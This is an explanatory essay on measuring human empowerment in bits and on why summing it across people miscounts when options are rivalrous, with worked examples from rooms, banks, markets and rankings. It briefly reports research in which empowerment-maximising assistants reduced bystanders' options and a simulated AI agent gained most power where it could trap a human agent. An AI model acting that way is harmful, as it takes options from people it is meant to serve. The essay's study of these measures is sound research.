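# Options that people cannot all use: rivalry and joint feasibility in summed human empowerment

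## Measuring one person's options in bits and adding them across people

In AI safety research, human empowerment is a measure of how far a person's actions can shape what happens later. It depends on the person's options, meaning the different outcomes they could bring about, and not on which one they would choose. Several groups of researchers have proposed building AI systems that raise or protect empowerment, and they have worked out the idea in some detail for a single person. But an AI system in a shared home, an office or a city affects many people at once, so its designers also need a way to combine the figures for different people. The obvious way is to add them, but the sum can mislead when people's options exclude one another. Suppose ten people in a locked room could each take the only key, and the door lets out one person and then shuts for good. Adding their options would count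 a way out for each of the ten, although only one of them can leave.

### Why leave goals out

The proposals start from the problem that a machine meant to help someone usually does not know what that person wants. In one established approach, the assistance game, the person and the machine pursue a common reward, but only the person knows its details and the machine has to learn them along the way. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, doubt that a machine can rely on such learning, because people's goals change and the same behaviour may fit more than one set of goals. They propose that the machine instead protect people's ability to reach a wide range of possible goals, without forming any view about which goals people actually have. It would still need models of how people act when they pursue a given goal and of how the world responds.

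Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, illustrate the intuition behind this with a corkscrew. They expect most people to say it is better to own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and attribute this to a general preference for being prepared. *AvE* (2020), short for "assistance via empowerment", applies the same idea to machines that help people. Its method favours actions that increase the human's empowerment, so that the person can "more easily reach whichever goal they want".

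Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, a coding assistant learned only from human-written text, without human ratings. It learned to fill in the passages that anyone would have written the same way and to leave the real decisions to the programmer. In a user study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time. The study was small and covered one kind of task, and the objective covers only one user.

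### Empowerment as channel capacity

The bit comes from communication theory. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) measured information by logarithms, partly because engineering quantities such as time or the number of relays tend to grow linearly with the logarithm of the number of possibilities. A relay, a switch with two stable positions, stores one bit. Each additional relay doubles the number of joint positions, which adds one to the base-2 logarithm of that number, so N relays have 2^N positions and store N bits.

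Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, applied this to action. They treated an agent's actions as a signal, the agent's later sensory state as the received message, and the world in between as the channel. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the largest amount of information about the actions that can turn up in the later state. Write A for a sequence of actions and S for the state that follows. Then

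Empowerment = max over p(a) of [ H(S) − H(S | A) ]

Here H is entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity, measured in bits. H(S) is the uncertainty about the outcome when the agent's actions are unknown, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once they are known. The difference measures how much of the outcome the actions determine. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions p(a) on the available actions, because the measure concerns what the agent could do rather than what it will do.

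The original definition of empowerment counts only differences that the agent can perceive. Later work on AI assistance mostly replaces the agent's sensor reading with the state of the world. In this sense, which is the one that matters for human power, empowerment is the most information, in bits, that a person's actions can carry into the later state of the world.

When every action has one certain result, H(S | A) is zero. H(S) is largest when all the reachable outcomes are equally likely, and with k outcomes it then equals log2 k. Two reachable outcomes give 1 bit, four give 2 bits and ten give about 3.32. The number of actions makes no difference in itself. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), by the same three authors, points out that an agent with a hundred actions and a single result has no control. The paper also describes a grid on which an agent can step in four directions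 or stand still. The agent can reach 5 cells in one move (2.32 bits), 13 in two (3.70 bits) and 61 in five (5.93 bits). If the grid contains a box that the agent can see and push, the box's final position becomes part of the outcome, and five-step empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits.

Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose a person has one button for a left door and one for a right door, and each button opens its own door nine times in ten and the other door once in ten. The person sends the most information by pressing each button half the time. Both doors are then equally likely to open, so H(S) is 1 bit. Once the button is known, the 10% chance of error leaves 0.47 bits of entropy. Empowerment is the difference, 0.53 bits, which is just over half of the 1 bit the person would have without noise. If each button opened either door with equal probability, empowerment would be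 zero, even though both doors would still open often.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) drops the maximum and uses "effective empowerment", the same difference of entropies computed for how people actually behave. This measure is easier to use in training, but it reflects a person's habits as well as their options.

### Power as the ability to reach goals

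Empowerment doesn't take a person's goals into account, which can be a defect. A heating panel with a broken temperature dial and a display that can show any of a thousand colours gives almost 10 bits of empowerment. A panel with a plain display and four working temperatures gives only 2 bits, yet anyone who is cold would choose it over the first. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that this mismatch can grow without limit. An assistant that maximises empowerment can choose an interface with wide influence over irrelevant details over one that lets the person attain every goal they might hold.

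Heitzig and Potham build their alternative on goals from the start. A goal, for them, is a set of states of the world that a person might want. For each possible goal g they compute C(g), the chance that the person would reach g if they were pursuing it, using a model of how that person, other people and the AI system behave. Delay reduces C(g) by a factor at each step. With a factor of 0.9, a certain goal three steps away counts as 0.729. The person's individual power is then

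I = log2 Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all possible goals and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1. Someone who can choose among k goals and be sure of attaining the chosen one has log2 k bits, the same as with empowerment.

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a list of requirements. Power should depend only on the chances of reaching goals, not on what the goals are, and an unreachable goal should add nothing. These requirements and a few technical conditions lead to a sum over goals. Delaying all goals equally should not change which of two situations gives more power, and only a power function such as C^ζ meets that condition. The logarithm follows from a requirement about independent situations, which also matters for adding across people.

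Raising the exponent ζ above 1 gives more weight to reliability. With ζ = 1, a person who has an even chance at each of two goals has the same power as a person who is certain of one and has no chance at the other. With any larger ζ the second person has more, because raising probabilities to a power above 1 shrinks small ones proportionally more than large ones. The choice of ζ can therefore reverse a ranking. Ten goals at a 30% chance each come to 1.58 bits if ζ = 1, more than the 1 bit for two certain goals, but with ζ = 2 they come to −0.15 bits, while the two certain goals still come to 1 bit.

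The two-door example allows a direct comparison of the measures. The figures apply when the person always presses the better button, nothing is lost to delay, and the possible goals are "left door open" and "right door open".

| Situation | Empowerment | Power, ζ = 1 | Power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each button always opens its own door | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each button opens its own door 9 times in 10 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
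| The same door opens whatever the person presses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either door opens at random | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The bottom row is the basis of Heitzig and Potham's case for ζ = 2. In the top row the person decides everything, and in the bottom row chance does. They argue that these two situations should lie equally far from zero, on opposite sides, and with k outcomes that happens only when ζ = 2. This is an argument from symmetry, and someone who did not share the taste for it could pick another value above 1 without breaking any of the requirements. (In their full model, power cannot fall below zero, because the present state always counts as a goal that the person has already attained.)

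The measures differ further when people make mistakes. Suppose a person with k options picks the intended one with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, individual power peaks at about 1.09 bits with six options and falls to 0.65 bits with twenty, barely more than with two. Empowerment keeps rising with each new option because it doesn't account for the person's mistakes.

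In simulations of random one-step environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that the two measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time, so a designer's choice between them matters. When outcomes are certain and each is somebody's possible goal, however, both measures reduce to log2 k, and adding them across people works the same way.

### Why bits seem to add

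A person who can choose any of three dinners and any of four films has twelve possible evenings. The counts multiply, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum: log2 12 = log2 3 + log2 4, or 3.58 = 1.58 + 2. Heitzig and Potham require their measure of power to add in the same way. If a person faces two situations that do not interact, and the goals are pairs with one goal from each, the person's total power must equal the sum of their power in each situation. Channel capacities also add when two channels do not affect each other.

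Bits add in the same way when the choices belong to different people. If ten people each own a bicycle and can either ride out or stay at home, each has two certain outcomes and so 1 bit. The group has 2^10 = 1,024 possible patterns of riders and stayers, and log2 1,024 is 10 bits, the total of the ten individual figures. Adding the raw counts would give 20, which is not the number of anything the group can do. Adding bits gives the logarithm of the number of patterns open to the group, without the need to list them.

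The total also has some appeal on grounds of fairness. Doubling the number of outcomes a person can bring about with certainty adds one bit, however many they had before. A single extra outcome therefore adds more for people who have few. It adds 0.58 bits for someone who had two and less than a thousandth of a bit for someone who had two thousand.

Yang and colleagues tried such a total. They had first trained assistants in small grid worlds, with walls and movable boxes, to maximise one user's empowerment while a bystander did something else. In 27% to 56% of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do, the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. As a possible remedy, they trained an assistant to maximise the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the single-user assistant had disempowered the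 bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the others, while the user earned less reward. They call the objective "joint empowerment", but "summed empowerment" is a safer name because the formula adds two separate figures and does not measure what the two people can do together.

Heitzig and Potham combine the individual figures with a formula that strongly penalizes inequality, instead of adding them. Like a sum, this formula takes only the individual figures as input. Their requirement about independent situations concerns one person facing two such situations, so it does not by itself justify a sum across people.

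That reading is justified only if people's options are independent, meaning that whatever one person chooses, every outcome open to the others stays open. The ten cyclists meet this condition because no one's ride takes away anyone else's bicycle, so all 1,024 patterns can happen. People who share a world often do not meet it, and the sum has no term for how one person's choices affect another's options. Salge and colleagues observe that when several agents act in one environment, their empowerment becomes intertwined, and that in some settings one agent can gain only at another's expense.

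## How the sum counts combinations that cannot happen

Listing a group's options as combinations, each naming one option for every member, shows what the sum leaves out. Suppose only two people, Ann and Ben, are in the locked room, and each can stay or leave. That makes four combinations. Both can stay, Ann can leave while Ben stays, or Ben can leave while Ann stays. They cannot both leave, because the door shuts for good behind whoever goes first. The joint feasible set is the list of combinations that can happen, and here it contains three of the four.

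### From a sum of bits to a list of combinations

Let k₁ be the number of options open to the first person, k₂ the number open to the second, and so on up to kₙ. Adding logarithms gives the logarithm of a product, so

log2 k₁ + log2 k₂ + … + log2 kₙ = log2 (k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ)

The product on the right is the number of ways to pick one option for each person if any option can go with any other. The sum of bits is therefore the logarithm of the number of all combinations, including those that cannot happen. For Ann and Ben, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2 bits, the base-2 logarithm of four, but one of those four combinations has both of them leaving, which cannot happen.

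The joint count uses the same unit but starts from the shorter list. It is the base-2 logarithm of the number of combinations in the joint feasible set, which for Ann and Ben is log2 3, or 1.58 bits. The excess is the sum minus the joint count:

Excess = log2 (k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ) − log2 (number of feasible combinations)

Ann and Ben have an excess of 0.42 bits. Since a difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, an excess of one bit means that half of the combinations counted in the sum cannot happen, and an excess of two bits means that three quarters cannot.

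Shannon drew the same distinction for signals. On a teletype, any of 32 symbols can follow any other, so each symbol carries 5 bits and the bits add up along the message. For telegraphy, he considered a rule against two spaces in a row and took the logarithm of the number of sequences that obey it, because adding up the symbols one by one would have included sequences that no operator could send.

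### Why the joint count cannot exceed the sum

The joint count never exceeds the sum as long as each person's figure includes every option available to them under at least one way the others could behave. For example, Ann's list must contain "leave" because she can leave if Ben stays.

The joint count cannot exceed the sum. In any feasible combination, Ann can take her option when the others take theirs, so that option is on her list. The same is true for everyone else, so the product counts every feasible combination. The feasible list therefore cannot be longer than the full one, and the logarithm of its length cannot be larger either.

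The two figures are equal only when every combination is feasible. The finite list of all combinations contains the list of feasible ones, so the two lists have the same length only if they are identical. Even one impossible combination makes the sum too high, though perhaps only slightly.

The joint count is also at least as large as the largest individual figure, because each option on a person's list appears in at least one feasible combination. If ten people share a room with one light switch, each of them can have the room lit or dark provided the others leave the switch alone. Each person therefore has 1 bit, and the sum is 10 bits. But everyone gets the same light, so only two combinations are feasible and the joint count is 1 bit, the minimum. The sum exceeds the joint count by 9 bits even though nobody uses anything up.

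A designer cannot avoid the problem by measuring the size of a list differently. *Generalized Hartley Measures on Credal Sets* (Bronevich and Rozenberg, 2021) sets out the standard requirements for measuring uncertainty about a value known only to lie in some finite set. A set with one member should measure zero, a set should never measure less than a smaller one inside it, renaming the members should make no difference, and the measures of two sets that combine freely should add. Only the logarithm satisfies all four requirements, apart from the choice of unit. The second and fourth are enough to prove the bound above, so with any measure that satisfies those two, summing people's options gives too high a total whenever some combinations are missing.

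The size of the overcount depends on which options are listed. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) put two simulated agents, one standing for a human and one for a powerful AI, in a maze of 31 cells. When the agents could share a cell, there were 31 × 31 = 961 joint positions. A rule against sharing left 930. Each agent could still stand on any cell, so the sum of their position bits stayed at 9.91, while the joint count fell to 9.86 bits, making the sum only 0.05 bits too high.

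The rule nevertheless markedly affected the agents' power, which the researchers measured as expected future reward averaged over many possible goals. When both agents planned far ahead, the AI agent had the most power in positions from which it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. A list of whole routes through the maze would show this effect, but a list of positions at a single moment does not, because the human agent loses the ability to get from one position to another.

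### The locked room in numbers

With ten people in the locked room, each can stay or leave, so each has 1 bit and the sum is 10 bits, which corresponds to 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. Only 11 of these are feasible, one in which everybody stays and ten in which exactly one person leaves. The other 1,013 all have two or more people leaving. The 11 feasible combinations correspond to log2 11 = 3.46 bits. The sum exceeds this by 6.54 bits, which means that it counts about 93 combinations for each one that can happen.

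Now suppose the door stays open and all ten people can leave in turn. Each person still has the same two options, so the sum is still 10 bits. All 1,024 combinations are now feasible, so the joint count is also 10 bits. The sum is therefore the same for a room that everyone can leave and a room that only one person can leave. Any other formula that uses only the ten individual figures will also give the same result for both rooms. This includes Heitzig and Potham's inequality-averse formula if each person's figure is 1 bit in both rooms.

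Between the two cases are doors that let out a limited number of people before they shut.

| Most people who can leave | Sum (bits) | Feasible combinations | Joint count (bits) | Excess (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 3.46 | 6.54 |
| 2 | 10 | 56 | 5.81 | 4.19 |
| 5 | 10 | 638 | 9.32 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 10 | 1,023 | 9.999 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 0 |

The excess falls much faster than the number of people left inside. If the door lets out five, at least five people must stay, but the excess is well under one bit because most of the 1,024 combinations have no more than five people leaving. The excess measures how many combinations are missing and gives no extra weight to the ones people are likely to want. In a fire, the only combination that matters is the one in which all ten leave. A door that lets out nine rules out only that combination, so the excess is just a thousandth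 of a bit.

The excess also grows with the number of people. With one exit and n people, the sum is n bits and the joint count is log2(n + 1) bits. Adding an eleventh person raises the sum by a full bit but the joint count by only 0.13 bits. With a hundred people, the sum is 100 bits and the joint count is 6.66 bits, so about 93 of the 100 bits are excess.

Each individual figure can still be correct. Each of the ten people can leave if the others stay where they are, and the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who devised the locked room example, argued that each of them really is free to leave. But the sum of the ten figures is not the logarithm of the number of things the group can do, which is the interpretation that made bits attractive for groups.

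### Adding bits and adding options

In the locked room, summing the options of ten people gives ten exits when only one is usable, which is ten times the true number. The error is larger for a sum of bits, which stands for 1,024 combinations when the group has 11, a factor of 93. Each further person adds one exit to the sum of options but doubles the number of combinations that the sum of bits stands for.

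The raw total of people's options can also be larger or smaller than the number of feasible combinations. Counting both staying and leaving, the ten people in the locked room have 20 options in total but only 11 feasible combinations. The ten cyclists also have 20 options, but 1,024 feasible combinations. The proof above concerns products, so it doesn't bound a raw total in either direction.

A correction that gives the right number of exits can still give the wrong total in bits. Suppose each person in the locked room gets credit for a tenth of an exit, because ten people share it. The exits then correctly add up to one. But each person would have 1.1 options, staying plus a tenth of leaving, and ten times log2 1.1 is 1.38 bits, less than half the joint count of 3.46 bits.

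### When options need other people's help

So far, each person's list has included everything they could do given at least one way the others might behave. If a designer makes a less generous assumption about the others' behaviour, the sum can be too low instead of too high.

Suppose a heavy door opens only when two people push it together. If the designer assesses each person on the assumption that the other does nothing, each can reach only one outcome, a closed door, so each has 0 bits and the sum is 0. But together they can choose whether the door is open or closed, which is 1 bit. The proof no longer applies, because "door open" is part of a feasible combination but is on neither person's list.

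This error has no upper limit. If two people can carry a piano into any of eight rooms but neither can lift it alone, their joint empowerment is 3 bits, while their individual empowerments sum to 0 bits. With 1,024 places to put the piano, the shortfall would be 10 bits.

Assuming that the others do nothing overstates a person's empowerment in the locked room, where other people can only get in the way, and understates it at the heavy door, where their help is essential. The table compares this assumption with two others. In the second row, everyone tries to leave the room (or pushes the door) half the time, and if several people go for the key, one of them, chosen at random, gets it.

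| Assumption about the others when assessing each person | Sum, locked room | Sum, two-person door |
|---|---|---|
| They do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| They act at random | 1.08 | 0.62 |
| They do whatever leaves this person most options | 10 | 2 |
| Joint count, for comparison | 3.46 | 1 |

The joint count for the door is 1 bit because the door is either open or closed for both people. The most generous assumption is that the other person is pushing, in which case each person can decide whether the door opens and so has 1 bit. The sum is then 2 bits, twice the joint count. For the same door, the sum can therefore be too low or too high, depending on how the designer assesses each person.

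The row for random behaviour matters in practice because Yang and colleagues estimate empowerment this way. Their program simulates many short futures for each first move a person could make. In these futures, all the other agents move at random, and so does the person for the two steps after the first move. The program then computes how much information the first move carries about where the person ends up.

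In both examples this assumption gives a sum below the joint count, and that is no accident. Write A and B for two people's actions, S for the outcome, and I(A; S) for the difference of entropies H(S) − H(S | A). If the two people act independently, then

I(A, B; S) = I(A; S) + I(B; S | A) ≥ I(A; S) + I(B; S)

The left side is the information that both actions together carry about the outcome. The equality splits this into what Ann's action contributes and what Ben's adds once we know Ann's. The inequality holds because Ann's action is independent of Ben's, so knowing it cannot reduce the information the outcome gives about what Ben did. For example, if the two-person door stays closed, that is weak evidence that Ben didn't push, but it is proof if we also know that Ann pushed.

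The information that the two actions together carry about the outcome cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of joint outcomes. When every assessment uses the same independent random behaviour, the sum cannot exceed that limit either. So at any one moment, and leaving sampling error aside, the total that Yang and colleagues gave their assistant to maximise cannot contain the overcount found in the locked room. Their method can undercount instead. It treats other people as noise, so an outcome that two people could reliably bring about by cooperating counts for little.

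Yang and colleagues credit the idea of such a total to van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*. However, van der Heiden and colleagues use a different formula, which computes the most information that all the agents' actions, taken as one joint action, can carry into the next state. They describe this as the empowerment the agents would have if they were "a single organism". If the outcome is who ends up outside the locked room, this joint-action empowerment is 3.46 bits, while the sum can be 10. If the outcome is whether the heavy door opens, it is 1 bit, while the sum can be 0.

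### The same overcount in payoffs

Something similar happens when power means the payoff a person could obtain instead of the number of options. Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner, posting as midco and TurnTrout, proved the central result in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021). The result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' payoffs add up to the same total however they play. Chess is an example if a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1 and a draw counts as a win for Black, since the total is then always zero.

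For each player, hold the other players' current strategies fixed and find the highest expected payoff the player could get by changing only their own. Call this the player's best attainable payoff. Stavrianos and Turner average it over the different goals a player might have, and use the result as their measure of power. If the constant total is c, then

sum of best attainable payoffs ≥ c

and the two sides are equal exactly when the players are at a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

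The proof compares each player's best attainable payoff with the payoff they now expect. The best attainable payoff is at least as large, because a player can always keep their current strategy. The expected payoffs add up to c, since every possible play of the game gives that total, so the best attainable payoffs add up to at least c. They add up to exactly c only if no player could improve on their current strategy, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

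Suppose two players each show heads or tails on a coin. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match, and the second wins 1 from the first if they differ. If both always show heads, the first already gets 1, and the second could get 1 by switching to tails. Their best attainable payoffs add up to 2, although their actual payoffs always add up to 0. If both show heads three times in four at random, each could average 0.5 by changing strategy while the other does not, so the sum is 1. If both show heads half the time at random, they are at the Nash equilibrium, where neither can average more than 0 and the sum is 0.

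Stavrianos and Turner explain the gap by saying that a mistake is "double-counted". The player who makes it could gain by correcting it, and the opponent could gain by exploiting it, but the two gains cannot both happen. In a chess game between two beginners, each could win by playing perfectly against the other's actual moves, so both have the power to win even though only one of them can.

The locked room becomes a game of this kind if a guard picks one person by lot and lets them out when nobody reaches for the key. Leaving is worth 1 and staying 0, and exactly one person always leaves, so the total payoff is always 1. While everyone sits still, each of the ten could leave for certain by reaching for the key, so their best attainable payoffs add up to 10. Once everyone is reaching, each has a one in ten chance of leaving and cannot improve on it. The sum is then 1, so competition has removed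 the overcount, although one person leaves in both cases.

Unlike information, expected payoffs can be added even when the events exclude one another, so ten one-in-ten chances of leaving add up to one expected exit. In the original locked room, if everyone else is reaching for the key, a person who joins in has a one-in-ten chance of leaving. That gives each person roughly a twentieth of a bit and the group a sum of about half a bit, far below the joint count of 3.46 bits.

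One reader of the post objected that the theorem only restated the obvious point that better play by one side in such a game leaves less for the other. Turner replied that the result had come as a surprise, since the natural guess had been that the players' power would always add up to a constant. The total can vary because the measure changes one player's strategy at a time and then adds up results from different situations, just as the sum of bits adds up ten departures that each require the other nine people to stay.

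Stavrianos and Turner also suspected that when all players have identical payoffs, the sum equals the total of the best payoffs each player could get by choosing everyone's actions. The two-person door shows that this does not hold for every way of playing. Suppose both people get 1 if the door opens and 0 otherwise, and neither is pushing. Neither can gain by pushing alone, so they are at a Nash equilibrium and their best attainable payoffs add up to 0, even though they would get a total of 2 if both pushed.

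## Why options exclude one another: scarce resources, rank and first moves

The sum is too high for the locked room because there are too few exits, and a door that stayed open would remove the excess. Other conflicts are harder to remove. Options are rivalrous when one person's use of an option removes or reduces another's. This can happen because people draw on one limited resource, compete for places in a ranking, or lose an option to whoever acts first. A larger supply, a rule of turns or a new institution can resolve some of these conflicts, but each fails in some cases.

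### Claims on one resource

In *Functionings and Capabilities*, Basu and López-Calva (2002) compare two gatherings of a hundred people. At a cocktail party with ten chairs, most guests prefer to stand, and one chair stays empty all evening. In a train compartment with ten seats, one seat also stays empty, but only because the passengers are too polite to grab it. Basu and López-Calva think that every guest at the party has the freedom to sit and that the passengers on the train do not, even though the same number of people sit in each. They conclude that one person's freedom can depend on what other people want.

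The joint feasible set is the same in both cases. Each person can sit or stand, so the sum is 100 bits. At most ten can sit, which leaves about 19 trillion combinations, or 44.1 bits, and an excess of 55.9 bits. Neither total depends on how many people want a seat, so the excess is as large at the party, where nobody minds, as on the train.

More seats would reduce the excess on the train, and a hundred seats would remove it. Taking turns can also remove it with only ten seats. If the journey lasts ten hours and the passengers change places every hour, each of the hundred can sit for an hour, and every combination of their choices between sitting for an hour and standing throughout is possible. Turns don't help a passenger who needs to sit the whole way, or eleven passengers who all need the same hour.

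A fixed rota can also take options away. Suppose Ann and Ben share a car for a weekend, and each can drive on Saturday, drive on Sunday or stay at home. With three options each, the sum is 3.17 bits. They cannot both take the car on the same day, so seven of the nine combinations are feasible and the joint count is 2.81 bits. A rota that gives Ann Saturday and Ben Sunday leaves each of them two options, and all four combinations are feasible. This reduces the excess to zero, but it also reduces the joint count to 2 bits. In return, each gets a trip that the other cannot block.

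### Deposits that not everyone can withdraw

A bank lets each customer withdraw at any time, although it could not pay them all at once. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) presents the standard model of this. The bank's investments grow if it leaves them alone but return only the original amount if it stops them early. Some depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance who. To insure depositors against this risk, the bank promises early withdrawers a little more than they put in, at the expense of those who can wait.

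Suppose ten people each deposit $100 in a bank. The bank invests the money, which doubles if left alone, and promises $125 to anyone who withdraws early. If two people withdraw early, the bank pays them $250 in total, and the remaining $750 grows to $1,500, or $187.50 for each of the other eight. If all ten try to withdraw early, the bank has only $1,000, so it pays the first eight in the queue and has nothing left for the last two.

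Each depositor can take $125 early or wait, so the sum is 10 bits. Only the 11 combinations in which nine or ten people collect $125 are impossible, so the excess is just 0.016 bits. Yet ruling out those few combinations is enough to cause a bank run. Once more than six people withdraw, those who wait get less than $125, so anyone who expects a rush has a reason to join it. The model therefore has two equilibria. In one, only the people who need money withdraw, and in the other, everyone does. Diamond and Dybvig point out that almost anything that makes depositors expect a run can start one, even if nothing is wrong with the bank.

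In the first of two institutional changes they examine, the bank suspends payments after a set number of withdrawals. If it stops after two, everyone who waits will get at least $187.50, so nobody who can wait gains by rushing. But the limit reduces the feasible combinations to 56, the same as for a door that lets out two people, and the excess rises from 0.016 to 4.19 bits. The depositors are safer despite the larger excess, because the limit excludes only withdrawals that nobody needs to make. This depends on the bank knowing how many people will need money early. If a third person needs money early, they won't get any at that point.

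The second change is deposit insurance from the government. If all ten people withdraw, the bank owes $1,250 and has $1,000, so the government must raise the other $250 in tax. In the model it can tax people who have already withdrawn, which would leave each of the ten with $100. All ten can now withdraw, but they still cannot each have $125 to spend. The insurance removes the reason to run, because waiting now pays more whatever the others do. If the number of people who will need money early is known, no run occurs and the government never collects the tax.

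### What each person could buy

Markets create the same kind of conflict without a queue. Every customer in a supermarket could afford the last loaf, but only one can buy it. Basu described this problem in 1987, and Basu and López-Calva raise it in a survey of the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen developed. A person's capability is the set of things they could manage to do or be, including those they never choose. When several people choose, each person's options depend on what the others pick.

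Suppose Ann has ten apples, Ben has ten loaves, and one apple trades for one loaf. If each of them uses their whole budget, Ann can end up with any of 11 bundles, from ten apples and no loaves to no apples and ten loaves. So can Ben, and the sum is 6.92 bits. But Ann's choice determines what is left for Ben, so only 11 pairs of bundles are feasible and the joint count is 3.46 bits, half the sum. Basu and López-Calva call a person's belief that they can choose anything in their budget set "in a sense, illusory". They infer only that the size of the budget set is too simple a measure of people's freedom in markets, not that those people are unfree.

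Basu and López-Calva add a second objection. Suppose someone lets Ben choose from extra bundles that he could not previously afford but likes less than the one he already buys. Ben and Ann still buy what they bought before, yet Ben has more options. They think the assessment of a society should not depend on such ploys. The joint count has the same weakness, because some of the extra bundles are compatible with something Ann can afford.

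The conflict disappears if the list contains moves instead of results. As Basu and López-Calva note, a player in a game has the same set of strategies whatever the other players choose. In the locked room, all ten people can reach for the key at once, so all 1,024 combinations of reaching and not reaching are feasible. But we can no longer tell from this list who can get out, which is what people in the room care about. Basu and López-Calva conclude that interdependence makes capabilities much harder to measure in practice, and that researchers may for now have to measure what people actually achieve.

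Other people can also affect what someone can afford. Basu and López-Calva describe a model by the economist Anthony Atkinson in which a bicycle lets workers earn more in a neighbouring village. Suppose workers' earnings are spread evenly between $1,000 and $2,000 a year. A bicycle costs $400 to make, lasts a year and raises its owner's earnings by half, so it would add at least $500 to any worker's earnings. But a monopolist's most profitable price is $700, which excludes everyone who earns less than $1,400. If the top earnings rise to $2,400 and the spread stays even, that price becomes $800, and a worker on $1,500 can no longer gain from buying a bicycle. Competition would bring the price down to $400, and everyone would have a bicycle. This case has no excess, because all the workers who can afford a bicycle can buy one at the same time. The richer workers' earnings remove an option from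 poorer workers, so the individual figures already reflect the loss.

### Rank and other positional goods

Some goods do not become more plentiful as the economy grows. The economist Fred Hirsch called them positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), but did not define the term clearly. In *What is a positional good?*, Tyssedal (2025) reconstructs the meaning as scarce goods whose supply can increase little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Hirsch's examples include paintings by old masters, beautiful landscapes, suburban land and leadership jobs. As people grow richer, more of them want such goods, and access comes to depend on having more money or better qualifications than others.

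The count depends on whether the options specify quality. Suppose ten people can drive on a road that carries only five cars at full speed. If the options are "drive" and "stay at home", all ten can drive and the excess is zero, however slow the traffic. If the options are "drive at full speed" and "do not drive at full speed", 386 of the 1,024 combinations are impossible and the excess is 0.68 bits. The list of options has to include speed, quiet or whatever else crowding spoils, or the conflict will not appear in either total.

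An institution can help with roads. In *Note Biografiche*, reflecting on his father's work 25 years later, Donald Hirsch suggests that a city could give each resident a voucher for a fixed amount of road space. If residents cannot sell their vouchers, they can all use them, and the excess is zero. If they can trade, road space goes to those who will pay most, and he expects poorer people to get less. Trading also brings back the problem of budget sets, since any one resident might be able to buy a neighbour's voucher, but they cannot all do so.

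The top places in a ranking are even harder to supply. Tyssedal quotes the economist Robert Frank, who described them as "fixed inescapably by the laws of simple arithmetic". Suppose ten people compete in a ranking without ties, and each could take any of the ten ranks depending on how the others perform. Each person has log2 10 = 3.32 bits, and the sum is 33.2 bits. But once someone is first, only nine ranks are left for the next person, then eight, and so on. The number of possible orderings is

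10! = 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800

and its base-2 logarithm is 21.8. The excess is 11.4 bits, so only about one in 2,756 of the combinations counted in the sum can happen. The excess also grows with the group. It is 1.14 bits per person for ten people, 1.40 for a hundred, and approaches 1.44 for very large groups.

Doubling everyone's income would leave the same 3,628,800 orderings. Growth can even increase the overcount. Suppose a firm has one leadership post and two people qualified for it. If rising incomes allow eight more people to qualify for the one post, the excess rises from 0.42 to 6.54 bits, as it would if eight more people joined Ann and Ben in the locked room. Hirsch expected candidates in this position to spend ever more on education without improving their chances, and compared them to a crowd: "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better" (quoted in Drissen's *A Losing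 Game*).

Hirsch called this kind of competition zero-sum. Tyssedal accepts that only as a rough description, because people can sometimes slightly increase a nearly fixed supply, and because the effort of competing can leave the group worse off overall. Drissen prefers "win-lose", since one person's gain requires another's loss but the gain and loss need not be equal. Whichever description is right, the calculation of the excess requires only that two people cannot hold the same place.

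Changing the institution can reduce the excess by changing what counts as a place. The judges could let several people tie for first place, or the group could hold ten separate contests instead of one. The table shows the effect for ten people.

| Arrangement | Options for each person | Sum (bits) | Joint count (bits) | Excess (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking, no ties | Any of ten ranks | 33.2 | 21.8 | 11.4 |
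| One ranking, ties allowed | Any of ten ranks | 33.2 | 26.6 | 6.6 |
| One ranking, no ties | Be first or not | 10 | 3.32 | 6.68 |
| Ten rankings, no ties | Be first in at least one, or in none | 10 | 9.999 | 0.001 |

With ten rankings, each person can lead a different one, and the only impossible combination is that nobody leads any of them. This helps people who want to be the best at something, but not ten people who all want to win the same race. Each ranking still has its own excess of 11.4 bits.

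Friedman, in *The Economics of Status*, gives a related reason to doubt that status has a fixed total. People who believe an advertisement gain status in their own eyes by buying the product, while people who do not believe it lose nothing by going without. If people use different standards, more of them can rank high by the standard they care about. *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025), by contrast, warns that rich societies may become less peaceful if status competition comes to dominate them, and that markets may handle this kind of scarcity badly. *Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, accepts that status cannot rise on average but finds no general reason to expect more status-seeking in richer societies, because changes in prices may outweigh the effect Hirsch predicted.

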